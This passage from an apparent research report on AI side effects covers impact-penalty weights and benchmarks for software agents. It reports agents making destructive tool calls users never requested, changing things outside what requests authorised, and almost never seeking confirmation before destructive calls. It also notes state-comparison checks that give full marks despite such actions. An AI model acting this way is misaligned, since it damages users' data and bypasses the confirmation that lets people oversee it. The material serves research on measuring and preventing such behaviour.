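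This position is useful only if the necessary input is small. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that it is. It proves a lower bound on how much information about the true reward a safe reward function must contain, and describes conditions under which that amount is prohibitive. But the theorem is about reward functions, and an impact penalty also uses a baseline, which may reduce how much people have to specify.

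For the cases in this report, the missing input is often small. One option is to give each variable a weight $w_i$ and replace the variable count with

$$\sum_{i \in D(\pi)} w_i.$$

Krakovna and colleagues made a similar suggestion for relative reachability, with weights on states that a program could learn from human feedback. The table shows which weights would settle some of the earlier cases if all the others are 1.

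| Case | Input that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Cutting the power to a factory | a weight above 20 on the fire alarms, treated as one variable |
| Deleting an allergy record or greeting 10,000 patients | a weight of about 10,000 on a patient's death |
| Spilling the husband's bath water | a protected variable for the water in that bucket |
| Breaking three of twelve eggs | a statement that the eggs are interchangeable |
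| Swapping two gold rings | a variable for which ring belongs to whom |

In the factory, cutting the power changes 81 variables and flipping the switches changes 100, so a weight above 20 on the alarms makes cutting the power count as the larger side effect. The same weight has no effect on the mechanism count, because the alarms still follow their usual rule. To reverse the order there, people would have to put a weight above 50 on the breaker, which means working out for themselves what the breaker controls.

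A list of protected variables is simpler than a set of weights, but someone has to think of including the fire alarms before the agent cuts the power. Designers had the same difficulty with separate penalties for vases and sockets. Lindner and colleagues describe a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which the system shares this work by asking a person which features of its surroundings it may change, choosing the most informative questions.

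The way people have arranged their surroundings is a third source of input. Lindner and colleagues also describe a 2019 method by Rohin Shah and others that infers what people care about by assuming they have already arranged the world to suit themselves. If a fragile vase is still intact in a busy room, people have probably been walking around it. A lidded bucket of water kept on a shelf for months would be similar evidence. But forgotten junk can also stay in place for months, and nobody could work out from the placement of two identical rings in a box which one was a grandmother's. Krakovna and colleagues expected the method to interfere with ordinary events in changing environments, because it uses the starting state as its baseline.

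### How researchers check software agents

Software already has named objects and fields, so a program can record what changed without learning any variables. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of how well models use software tools, includes such a check. It compares the state an agent leaves in a simulated service with the state a reference solution leaves.

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) show in *CAREFUL-Bench* that such a comparison gives full marks to an agent that deletes and recreates a file, and to one that ends up in the wrong folder, because the check skips hidden fields. When they replayed the logged calls one at a time, the leading model of 11 lost 14.5 percentage points for destructive calls that the user hadn't requested.

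They also ran each of the 128 available functions and compared the state before and after to work out what it does. This identified 79 functions that only read data and 49 that change it, along with the fields each one changes. This took few human choices, though they excluded four items from the comparison, including a timestamp and random-number generators. The resulting list is the closest thing in current practice to a value-free list of effects.

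Deciding which of the 49 functions are destructive required judgement. Two people and two language models labelled them separately, and all four agreed on 38. For example, they disagreed about whether overwriting a file counts as deleting data and whether filing a support ticket counts as reaching another person. A majority vote among three of the annotators gave 17 destructive functions. The final rule required only one vote and gave 24.

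Another approach is to declare effects in advance. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, label every tool as pure, read, write or destructive, and require an agent to get confirmation before using a destructive tool. They separate write tools from destructive ones "by consequence, not by mechanism". Sending an email only adds a message to a mailbox, but it counts as destructive because the recipient has read it, a distinction that a mechanism count would miss.

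*Task Success Is Not Enough* uses lists of authorised changes instead. Unauthorised changes occurred in 5.5% of runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 25.9% with Qwen 3.5 Plus, although both completed most tasks. Unauthorised changes were about twice as common when the target was part of a series or had related records in another program.

| Check | What a program does | What people choose |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing final states | finds differences from a reference | the reference solution and the fields to compare |
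| Comparing states before and after each function | finds which fields the function changes | the fields to leave out |
| Declaring effects in advance | checks that the agent followed the rule for each label | the labels and the rules |
| Listing authorised changes | finds changes outside the list | what each request permits |

Declarations help only if agents use them. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets providers mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but these marks are only advisory. When Kovalenko and Redchych added such information to the tool descriptions, they found no measurable change in any of eight models.

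Requiring confirmation lets the user judge an action when the agent is about to take it, so nobody has to write down weights beforehand. In a version of the benchmark where a simulated user answered confirmation requests, 712 conversations required a destructive call. No model completed more than six of these conversations with every destructive call confirmed.
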